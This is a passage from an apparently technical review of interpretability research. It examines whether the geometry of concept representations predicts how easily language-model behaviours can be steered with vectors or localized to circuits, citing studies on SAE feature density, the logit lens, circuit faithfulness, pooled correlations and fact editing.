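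If a space holds more concepts than dimensions, the difference vector doesn't determine which concepts changed, and those concepts may affect how the model responds to steering. Gao, Zhang and colleagues tested this on 100 concepts. For each prompt, they found the steering strength at which the concept first appeared in the output. Prompts with similar difference vectors did not need similar strengths (correlation −0.034). This fits their theory, but a noisy measure of when a concept first appears could also explain it.

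*When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) instead uses the model's internal states during a steering attempt, before the model finishes writing, to predict whether the attempt will succeed. This can save computation, but it doesn't help researchers decide beforehand which behaviours to study.

### Crowded SAE features take less force

Researchers can use an SAE's weights to forecast the results of steering with its features, without running the model. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) measured how crowded each feature's surroundings are using neighbour density, the average cosine similarity between the feature's direction and the 50 most similar directions in the dictionary.

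Khan and colleagues selected features that were more active on harmful requests than on neutral text, and kept between 75 and 300 per experiment. They then added each feature's direction at increasing strengths, up to 20, while the model answered 100 harmful requests. They measured steering difficulty as the lowest strength that raised the refusal rate by 10 percentage points. Some features never raised it that much, and they report rank correlations between density and difficulty with and without these features.

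| Model and layer | Depth | All features | Only features that reached the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 77% | −0.21 | −0.29 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20, larger SAE | 77% | −0.39 | −0.44 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 22 | 85% | −0.22 | −0.51 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 24 | 92% | −0.15 | −0.13 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 48% | −0.52 | −0.546 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 36 | 86% | −0.26 | −0.33 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 15 | 47% | −0.19 | −0.19 |
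| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 23 | 72% | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| Qwen3-8B, layer 18 | 50% | +0.28 | 0.01 |

In Gemma and Llama, crowded features tended to need less force. A forecaster should look at the column for all features rather than the last column, which Khan and colleagues emphasize, because nobody knows before steering which features will respond. In the column for all features, the relationship is mostly weak, and in Qwen it has the opposite sign. It also faded in the deepest layer tested in each Gemma model.

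Density could roughly rank features by the steering strength they needed, but it couldn't predict that strength. When Khan and colleagues fitted a model to some features and tested it on others, the explained variance was between −0.01 and 0.07 in four experiments. In the fifth, at layer 36 of Gemma-2-9B, it was −0.70, much worse than always guessing the average. They attribute this to the coarse scale of strengths. In the first experiment in the table, for example, 87 of the 88 features that responded needed a strength of 2, 3 or 5. With the larger SAE, though, density ranked features better than a trial run at strength 1 did (0.44 against 0.34, ignoring sign).

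Crowded features are probably easier to steer because they overlap with their neighbours. If two features have a cosine similarity of 0.3, adding 10 units of one also adds about 3 units along the other. In Gemma-2-9B, the neighbours of easily steered features were 3.4 times as closely aligned with the average refusal direction as the neighbours of features that were hard to steer. Steering a crowded feature may therefore also activate other refusal features. If so, the result depends on which features lie near refusal and may not hold for other behaviours, which were not tested.

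Steering that takes little effort may also be less specific. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) uses a first-order approximation to argue that steering in a crowded neighbourhood is more likely to disturb other features. Khan and colleagues left side effects for later work.

Their measure of refusal was also crude. It searched for phrases such as "I cannot" and found only 57.5% of the refusals that an independent judge identified. They expect the missed refusals to have weakened the correlations. That is likely if the misses were random, but less certain if some features produce politely worded refusals that the search doesn't catch.

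### Directions that point at the output

A concept may be easier to steer if its activations already line up with the words the model would produce. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, tested this with the logit lens, which applies the model's own output matrix to the residual stream at an earlier layer, as though the model stopped there. The predictor is the share of prompts for which the correct next token then has the highest score. A second measure first passes the activation through a small trained network, which can recover answers stored in a less direct form. Together they define three regimes:

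| Small network recovers the answer | Output matrix recovers it directly | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | No method can steer the concept at this layer |
| Yes | No | A difference of averages fails, but a nonlinear method might work |
| Yes | Yes | A difference of averages works |

At layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B, for example, the small network recovered 88% of the answers to simple sums, while the output matrix recovered none. By layer 23, the output matrix recovered 69%. In a demonstration on the same model, Billa used a vector to try to turn answers about London into answers about Paris. The vector worked at layer 22, where the lens recovered some answers, but had no effect at layer 13, where the lens recovered none.

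To compare concepts, Billa wrote 25 sets of prompts, each with two possible answers and about 22 prompts per answer. Across 24 of them, the highest lens accuracy at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest increase in the target token's probability, in each of five models. These are the highest correlations in any of the steering studies, but three things qualify them:

- Across Billa's original concepts, which differed in the number of answers and the format of the prompts, the correlation was only 0.18 and not significant.
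- Concepts with a lens accuracy near zero can hardly be steered at all, which raises the correlation. Without them, it fell to about 0.5 in two of the smaller models, though it stayed between 0.84 and 0.93 in the other three.
- The predictor and the outcome overlap. One tests whether the output matrix turns activations into the right token, and the other is that token's probability. Deception has no such token.

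The lens also partly measures whether the model can do the task. For the original concepts, it recovered 47–95% of answers on prompts that Gemma answered correctly and at most 17% on the others. This may be why the forecast carried over between models. Lens accuracy in Gemma-2-2B had a rank correlation of 0.88 with steering success in Llama-3.1-8B, so a small model might be enough for a first screening.

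A trained probe's accuracy did not predict whether steering would work. In Gemma-2-2B, a linear classifier detected the concept with more than 93% accuracy at every layer, but steering in the early layers had no effect.

### Tasks that steer without being readable

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) found that steering usually worked even where the logit lens failed. Nadaf had expected the lens to fail wherever steering failed. The study used function vectors, which represent a task instead of an answer. Each is the average activation on prompts with worked examples minus the average on prompts without them. Nadaf tested 12 tasks, such as naming antonyms or capitals, in six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and counted steering or the logit lens as successful if its accuracy exceeded 10%.

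| | Steering works | Steering fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lens finds the answer | 58 | 3 |
| Lens doesn't find it | 10 | 1 |

The largest gap for capital cities was in the base Llama-3.1-8B. Steering reached 88% accuracy, but the correct token was among the lens's top ten on at most 5.6% of prompts at any layer. In a follow-up, a small trained network recovered the answer in five of the ten steerable but unreadable cases. In the other five, no decoder found it. (A separate test, which corrected the lens for differences between layers, started from 14 such cases and closed one.)

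Two details make the gap less surprising. Nadaf applied the lens to runs without steering, and the 5.6% came from the last layer, where the lens gives the model's own output. So without steering, the model rarely had the capital among its ten most likely next tokens, and there may have been little for the lens to detect. The scoring rules also differ. Steering succeeds if the answer appears anywhere in up to five generated tokens, whereas the lens succeeds only if the answer's first token is among the ten most likely next tokens. An answer that follows a quotation mark could count for steering but not for the lens.

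The conflict with Billa probably arises because the vectors are of different kinds. Billa's vectors push towards a particular answer, such as "Paris", so they work best late in the network, where activations line up with the output. A function vector acts more like an instruction. It works best in the early layers, and the remaining layers then carry out the task. Alignment with the output can therefore predict whether steering towards an answer will work, but not whether steering towards a task will.

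Nadaf also tested whether geometry predicts how well a function vector taken from one prompt wording works on another wording of the same task. The task alone explained 40–58% of the variation. The similarity in direction between vectors from the different wordings explained at most 1.1 percentage points more. A much simpler measure, the model's accuracy without examples or steering, predicted steering success well, with a correlation of 0.72 to 0.87 depending on the model.

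### The ruler can create the result

Comparisons of steering depend heavily on the strength of the added vector and the layer where it is added. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) show in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* how this can produce a false trend. They added vectors of the same raw strength at a fixed layer in Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and measured the probability of the target word. Larger models appeared easier to steer, but activations differ in size between models, so the same raw strength moved them by 12% of their length in one model and 27% in another.

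The trend was no longer significant when Wu and colleagues corrected the units, the measure of success, or the choice of layer and strength. A concept passes their stricter test if its vector favours it over a control concept, the control's vector does the opposite, and random vectors do neither. The table gives the share of concepts that passed.

| Qwen3 model | Fixed layer and strength | Layer and strength chosen on other concepts |
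|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 50% | 71% |
| 1.7B | 88% | 100% |
| 4B | 25% | 79% |
| 8B | 50% | 79% |
| 14B | 25% | 75% |

The columns come from different procedures, so only the pattern within each column is meaningful. Steerability seems to vary erratically and then collapse with a fixed setting, but it is fairly stable with a chosen one. In the remaining trend, the effect increased by 0.31 per doubling of size (confidence interval −0.11 to 0.73), so a moderate improvement with size is still possible.

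The same problem affects comparisons between behaviours. Braun steered every behaviour at layer 13, and Bas and Novak used layer 15 throughout. If behaviours have different best layers, a low score can mean that a behaviour is hard to steer or only that the researcher chose the wrong layer for it. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) points out that steering with a single direction can look unreliable at a fixed layer even when a strong intervention exists at another.

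As steering strength increases, the effect typically rises, peaks and then falls as the text becomes incoherent. A single strength can be too weak for one behaviour and too strong for another, so a fair comparison needs the best strength for each behaviour, chosen on prompts not used in the comparison, and a check that the text is still coherent.

### A narrower version of the fourth premise

These predictors measure whether a concept's examples point in a similar direction, whether that direction has close neighbours, and whether activations line up with the output. None of them measures how many dimensions a layer uses. No single number for a layer could explain why some of Braun's 36 behaviours were easier to steer than others, because all 36 involve the same layer of the same model.

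Directional agreement is mathematically linked to dimension. If all the differences $\Delta_i$ have the same length and their agreement is $A$, at least a share $A^2$ of their total squared length lies along the steering vector. Their stable rank (computed without subtracting the average) is therefore at most $1/A^2$, so an agreement of 0.5 means a stable rank of at most 4. The strong behaviour in the earlier example has an agreement of 0.95 and a stable rank of 1.1.

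Low agreement doesn't imply a high stable rank. The weak behaviour has an agreement of only 0.32, but its stable rank is also 1.1, because its differences lie mostly along the line for the letter. The days of the week are a clearer case. If they are evenly spaced around a circle, the seven steps from each day to the next add up to zero, so averaging them gives no steering vector, even though the whole concept subspace is a plane. Low agreement can therefore mean that a concept is spread over many dimensions, that something else varies more strongly, or that the concept is compact but curved.

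The evidence supports a limited link between geometry and steerability. When steering adds one fixed direction, behaviours whose examples agree on that direction tend to respond more reliably, at least on multiple-choice questions. Alignment with the output also predicts steerability well when the target is a single next token. The evidence does not show that a behaviour becomes harder to steer as its concept occupies more neurons or dimensions. The SAE results point the other way, since overlap with other features reduced the steering strength required.

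Even the narrow version may not be very useful for prediction. Measuring directional agreement takes labelled pairs of examples, and anyone who has them can calculate the steering vector with one subtraction and try it. A geometric measure would also have to predict success better than how often the unsteered model already performs the task, which predicted much of the success of Nadaf's function vectors. So far, geometry has most clearly helped people search for a layer to steer after they have already chosen the behaviour.

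## Whether distributedness predicts which behaviours can be traced to a circuit

Finding a circuit for a behaviour comes much closer to localizing it than finding a steering vector does, because the circuit has to reproduce the behaviour with the rest of the model switched off, while the vector only has to push the model towards it. Researchers usually judge a circuit by its size. For example, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that models in which most weights are zero have circuits about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models with a similar loss, and presents this as evidence that the sparse models are easier to interpret.

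If distributedness predicts tractability, behaviours whose concepts take up more neurons or dimensions should have larger circuits.

### How researchers measure a circuit's size

Circuit size is the number of components or edges that a model needs in order to perform a behaviour about as well as before. A common procedure has four steps:

1. Pair each prompt with a corrupted version that calls for a different answer, and choose a score, such as how strongly the model prefers the right name to the wrong one.
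2. Rank all edges by their estimated effect on the score.
3. Keep the top $k$ edges as they are, and give every other edge the value it has on the corrupted prompt.
4. Increase $k$ until the circuit's faithfulness reaches a target, generally 80% or more according to *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026).

Faithfulness is the share of the behaviour that the circuit recovers:

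$$F(k) = \frac{Y_k - Y_{\text{corrupt}}}{Y_{\text{full}} - Y_{\text{corrupt}}}.$$

Here $Y_k$ is the score with $k$ edges kept, $Y_{\text{full}}$ is the whole model's score on the normal prompts, and $Y_{\text{corrupt}}$ is its score on the corrupted ones. If the whole model scores 4 on normal prompts and −4 on corrupted ones, a circuit that scores 2.4 has a faithfulness of 6.4/8, or 80%.

The choice of target can change which of two models has the smaller circuit. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) compares two versions of GPT-2 on indirect object identification. Both had the same amount of extra training, but one was trained against an attacker that slightly altered its word vectors.

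| Edges kept | Faithfulness, ordinary training | Faithfulness, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| 2,000 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| 4,000 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| 8,000 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| 16,000 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

At a target of 70%, the ordinary version has the smaller circuit, with 512 edges against 1,000 for the adversarially trained version. The two tie at 85%. At 95%, the ordinary version needs 16,000 edges and the adversarially trained version needs 2,000, but this eightfold gap depends on using the smallest circuit that reaches the target. The adversarially trained version drops back to 92% at 4,000 edges and stays above 95% only from 8,000 edges on. Using that size instead would make the gap twofold.

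The count also depends on how finely researchers divide the model. Elimadi's graph of GPT-2 has 32,491 edges, while Senthil Kumar's has 2,041.

The values assigned to connections outside the circuit can matter even more. *FlyHack* (2026) describes a search for the connections that detect the direction of motion in simulated fly visual systems, each with 604 connections. When the researchers set all other connections to zero, they typically had to keep 320 connections under two ranking methods and all 604 under a third. When they instead set the others to their average activity for the same stimulus, a different search usually succeeded, keeping a median of 4.5 connections. Only 3 of those 16 circuits contained any path from the eye to the output. The rest could still succeed because the averages carried information about the stimulus.

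Weak behaviours can look distributed when they aren't. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) trace some of the worst faithfulness scores to the denominator, which is the size of the behaviour. If a circuit falls short of the whole model by 0.1 in probability, its faithfulness is 88% when the behaviour shifts the probability by 0.8, but only 50% when the behaviour shifts it by 0.2. The weaker behaviour will probably need more edges to reach the same faithfulness, even if it is no more distributed.

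### The outcome is also one of the measures

Circuit size is the number of components or connections that a behaviour causally depends on, so it is a measure of how distributed the behaviour is. One version of the forecasting claim, that behaviours which depend on many components have large circuits, is therefore true by definition.

Some predictors are only partly circular. Researchers could compute a participation ratio from the estimated effects of all the edges, as Senthil Kumar did, and use it to forecast circuit size. But the circuit search ranks edges by the same estimates, so a single dominant edge would make both the ratio and the circuit small. The forecast might still save work, because the estimates take little compute and the search can be slow, but it would use one measure of causal spread to predict another. To test whether geometry predicts tractability, researchers need a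 predictor they can compute without looking for the circuit, such as the dimension of a concept's subspace.

Testing whether distributedness predicts which behaviours can be traced also requires measuring more than circuit size, because a small circuit can be sufficient for a behaviour without being necessary. In a transformer built as a testbed for interpretability, *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports that a median of 12 neurons reached a faithfulness of 95%. For some prompts, however, removing those neurons left much of the prediction intact, because other neurons supported the same word. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) therefore scores the effect of removing a circuit, and the damage to other tasks, separately from the circuit's faithfulness.

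The circuits found for some concepts pass tests of necessity. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) studies the distinction between living and non-living things. Removing the 20 highest-ranked edges brought faithfulness below 10% in every model tested, while removing other sets of 20 did much less damage. A new search through the remaining edges found no strong backup circuit. This is good evidence that the behaviour depends on those edges, but it doesn't show that other behaviours survive without them.

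A sparse circuit can still be hard to understand. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### Stable circuits and specific circuits

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested whether a circuit stays the same across examples of a task and whether it is specific to that task. They studied five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks, including addition, indirect object identification and school science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the 10% of units with the largest estimated effects. They defined a task's circuit as the units selected in at least half of its examples.

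Consistency is the share of a single example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. The specificity gap is the drop in accuracy on a task from removing its own circuit, minus the average drop on that task from removing each of the other five tasks' circuits. If removing the addition circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 60 points, and removing the other circuits lowers it by 59 points on average, the gap is 1 point.

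| Units | Consistency (median) | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Whole components | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| MLP neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 points |

So circuits of whole components are stable but hardly specific at all, while circuits of neurons are specific but vary from example to example.

The result for components is less surprising given what the circuits contain. Gemma-2-2B has 234 components, so a circuit made of 10% of them has about 23. In the two Gemma models, more than 93% of the selected components were MLP layers. Gemma-2-2B has only 26 MLP layers, so each task's circuit included most of them and little else. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, of which 14 were MLP layers.

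The neuron result is more encouraging than the 3.9% figure makes it seem. In a model with 229,376 MLP neurons, one example's circuit has about 23,000, and 3.9% of that is about 900. Each neuron in the task's circuit appears in between half and all of the examples, so the task's circuit would have roughly 900 to 1,800 neurons, less than 1% of the total. Removing them usually harms that task much more than removing other tasks' circuits does. The exception was indirect object identification, where removing the neuron circuit had no effect on accuracy, probably because the model does that task mainly with attention heads. The task's circuit also leaves out about 96% of the neurons selected for any given example.

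Li and Subramani hoped that circuits made of SAE features might be both specific and consistent. In Gemma-2-2B, these circuits were about as specific as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent.

Li and Subramani estimated effects with two methods, and the choice of method affected the circuits more than the choice of task did. At the component level, the two methods' circuits for the same task shared 23% of their combined units, while one method's circuits for two different tasks shared 56%. The contrast between components and neurons appeared with both methods, though the specificity gap for components was larger with the second method, at 5.4 points.

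Using a fixed 10% of units may also hide some specificity, because when a task needs fewer, the selection will include general-purpose units. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) found that arithmetic and language tasks use largely separate circuits of edges in Qwen3-8B. The separation was clearer when each circuit was the smallest one that reached 85% faithfulness than when each was a fixed 2.5% of the edges.

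The wording of the prompts can change the circuit too. Wu and colleagues found that verb-agreement prompts given to GPT-2 fell into two groups according to their template. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between groups.

A similar dependence on the task appears in simulated nervous systems. Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues (2026), in *ApproxBrain*, searched a simulation of insect walking for the smallest set of neurons that could perform a task. When they changed only the task, the best set they found went from 155 neurons to 149. Most of these were inputs and outputs that the search had to keep. The two sets included 11 different optional neurons, only three of which were in both.

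These findings make it hard to say what a forecast of tractability should predict. The concept's dimension in a given layer is one number, but the same behaviour can have a consistent circuit at one level of detail and a specific circuit at another.

### Different circuits can do the same job

Two circuits can differ in structure but perform the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a simple copying task in which a model sees a sequence such as "A B C D", then other words, then "A B C", and has to continue with "D". They used words from four bands of frequency in the training data, and a mix of the bands as a fifth condition. They ran the circuit search three times per condition in each of five Pythia models, which produced 75 circuits.

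Circuits for rare words were larger than circuits for common words in four of the five models, but this does not show that the models process rare words with extra machinery. When Makou and colleagues added the edges found in only one condition to the edges common to all five conditions, the additions helped in the other conditions 81–97% as much as in their own. Repeated searches on the same kind of words also found different circuits. In the largest model, only 21–27% of the edges appeared in all three circuits, yet across the models, circuits worked almost equally well on the prompts from one another's searches.

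*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) calls this circuit non-uniqueness. A measured circuit size is therefore the size of one adequate circuit among several, and a smaller one may exist. Non-uniqueness may also explain some of the inconsistency that Li and Subramani found in neurons, if many of the neurons that vary can substitute for one another in producing the same answer. Makou and colleagues tested connections between components, so this explanation for neurons remains a guess.

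They also found that a looser test hides the problem by making accuracy look much higher. This test keeps every outgoing edge of a selected component, instead of only the edges that the search selected. In the largest model, it raised the accuracy of the edges common to all conditions by 85 percentage points.

### A correlation of 0.96 that disappears within each model

For each of their 75 circuits, Makou and colleagues compared the share of the model's edges that were in the circuit with the share of the circuit's edges that were common to all five conditions. The rank correlation between the two shares was 0.96 across all the models together, but averaged 0.01 within individual models.

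| Pythia model | Circuit's share of the model's edges | Share of the circuit common to all conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 70M | 30.9% | 73.7% |
| 160M | 12.3% | 50.7% |
| 1B | 9.1% | 38.9% |
| 410M | 4.4% | 36.4% |
| 1.4B | 2.8% | 27.2% |

The five models rank in the same order in both columns of averages, so the high figure from pooling the circuits mostly reflects differences between models.

The same thing could easily happen in a test of the forecasting claim. Imagine that researchers measure the dimension of four concepts in each of three models, then find a circuit for each:

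| | Behaviour 1 | Behaviour 2 | Behaviour 3 | Behaviour 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 8 dimensions, 80 edges | 8 dimensions, 120 edges | 12 dimensions, 80 edges | 12 dimensions, 120 edges |
| Medium model | 18 dimensions, 180 edges | 18 dimensions, 220 edges | 22 dimensions, 180 edges | 22 dimensions, 220 edges |
| Large model | 28 dimensions, 280 edges | 28 dimensions, 320 edges | 32 dimensions, 280 edges | 32 dimensions, 320 edges |

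The rank correlation between dimension and circuit size is 0.91 across all twelve cases but exactly zero within each model. In the large model, the two behaviours with 28 dimensions have circuits of 280 and 320 edges, and so do the two with 32 dimensions. The overall correlation could be reported accurately, yet the dimensions would not help someone decide which behaviour to trace first within a model.

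The pooled correlation isn't wrong, but it measures whether models with higher dimensions also have larger circuits, which is different from the forecasting claim. Even for that, the sample is three models, not twelve behaviours. A test of the forecasting claim should compute the correlation within each model, or subtract each model's averages from both measures before pooling.

Makou and colleagues compared 80 pairs of structural and functional measures. In 47 of them, a correlation that looked strong across models vanished or reversed within models. The same happened in 66 of the 80 pairs that compared structure with internal representations. Braun's comparison of 36 behaviours avoids this problem because all of the behaviours come from one model.

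The figure of 0.01 shouldn't count as evidence against the forecasting claim, either. Within each model, all the circuits were for the same copying task, and their sizes barely varied. In the 410-million-parameter model, they averaged 4.9% of the edges for low-frequency words and 4.1% for the most common ones. A relationship that holds across quite different behaviours could go unnoticed in such a narrow range.

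### A few units that everything depends on

A group of units can be tiny, consistent and necessary without helping to explain any particular behaviour. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, searched 21 models for the smallest set of units whose removal would multiply perplexity at least tenfold, and found sets of 3 to 45 units. In Gemma-7B, setting three units to zero raised perplexity from 10 to about $6 \times 10^{21}$. Removing 3 to 7 units from each of three models with 70 to 72 billion parameters reduced their scores to zero on all seven benchmarks, which included mathematics, programming and factual questions.

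The units work as a group. Llama-3.2-1B has four, and its perplexity is normally 18. Removing any three raised perplexity to at most 25, but removing all four raised it to 1.6 million.

Qin and colleagues call these units neurons, but most of them are outputs of the matrix that writes an MLP layer's result back to the residual stream, so they appear to be coordinates of the stream rather than hidden units. The search ranks units by how much their activations change when noise is added to the input. This favours units with large values, so the units it found may well be the outlier coordinates that distort the participation ratio. Qin and colleagues argue that the units are not merely outliers in scale, since the collapse was the same at three levels of numerical precision. That result rules out rounding errors, but the units could still have unusually large activations.

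If necessity were the only test, arithmetic, translation and deception would all localize perfectly to the same three units, because all three behaviours depend on them. The units fail the test of specificity because they are not particular to any one behaviour. A forecast calibrated on necessity alone would therefore predict that every behaviour is easy to trace.

### Where a fact is and where to edit it

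The best-known case in which finding a location did not prove useful involves facts. In causal tracing, a form of activation patching, researchers add noise to the subject of a prompt, such as "Eiffel Tower", and then restore the original activations one layer at a time to see which layers bring back the answer "Paris". ROME, an editing method that Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, changes a fact by rewriting weights in a single layer, and the natural choice is the layer that causal tracing identifies.

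Hase and colleagues tested this plan in 2023. They found that the layer where edits worked best was largely unrelated to the layer that causal tracing identified.

Later work suggests that how well causal tracing agrees with editing varies between models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares them in two models that write by filling in masked words. In LLaDA, the correlation between tracing scores and editing success across layers was 0.98. In Dream, it was only 0.33, because edits kept working in later layers where the tracing scores had fallen. Ablation and gradient estimates agreed with causal tracing in both models, so a fault in the tracing method probably doesn't explain the difference.

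The traced location may depend on how the prompt is phrased. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports that three phrasings of the same fact about the Eiffel Tower led to layers 16, 12 and 20. This result covers only one fact, but it matches the finding that different templates activate different circuits.

The inference also fails in the other direction, because a successful edit is little or no evidence that the model represents the behaviour at the edited location. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) developed a way to find the best possible edit at any chosen location. In the paper's example, the best edits at random locations could change the model's behaviour as effectively as retraining the whole model.

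A plausible reason is that every layer adds to the same residual stream. An edit can change an answer by adding a signal strong enough for later layers to pass on, and it can do this from many places, including ones that played no part in the original answer. Facts may therefore be easy to edit, hard to delete and, as Shone and Dunlap found, readable despite being distributed. A measure of distributedness would have to predict each outcome separately.

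### The direct test is missing

No published study seems to have measured the dimension of many behaviours' concepts and then tested how well circuit discovery worked on each behaviour. Without such a study, there is no direct evidence for or against the fourth premise as it applies to circuits.

Elimadi's experiment comes closest to testing whether distributedness predicts which behaviours can be traced to a circuit. It included six adversarially trained versions of GPT-2, which differed in the strength of the attack and in how much weight training gave to the attacked text. Elimadi measured two properties of the covariance spectrum, averaged over layers, and the number of circuit edges needed to reach 90% faithfulness.

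| Training | Decay exponent | Participation ratio | Edges for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (one model) | 0.923 | 3.815 | 4,000 |
| Adversarial, lower weight (three models) | 0.947 to 0.961 | 3.681 to 3.695 | 2,000 |
| Adversarial, higher weight (three models) | 0.964 to 0.987 | 3.716 to 3.782 | 1,000 |

The decay exponent and the participation ratio summarise the same spectrum but would have led to different forecasts of circuit size. The decay exponent puts the three groups in the right order, since a steeper spectrum goes with a smaller circuit. The participation ratio does not, because it is highest for the ordinary model, which has the largest circuit, but among the adversarially trained models a lower ratio goes with a larger circuit. All seven ratios also lie within 4% of one another.

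Even the decay exponent's success is weak evidence, because more adversarial training could have changed the spectrum and the circuit independently. The relationship disappears at a target of 85%, where six of the seven models need 1,000 edges and the other needs 2,000. The main comparison also covers only indirect object identification. Elimadi measured a second behaviour, but the adversarially trained models performed it less well, so their circuits are not comparable. The experiment compares different models on a fixed behaviour, whereas a researcher choosing what to trace usually has one model and many behaviours.
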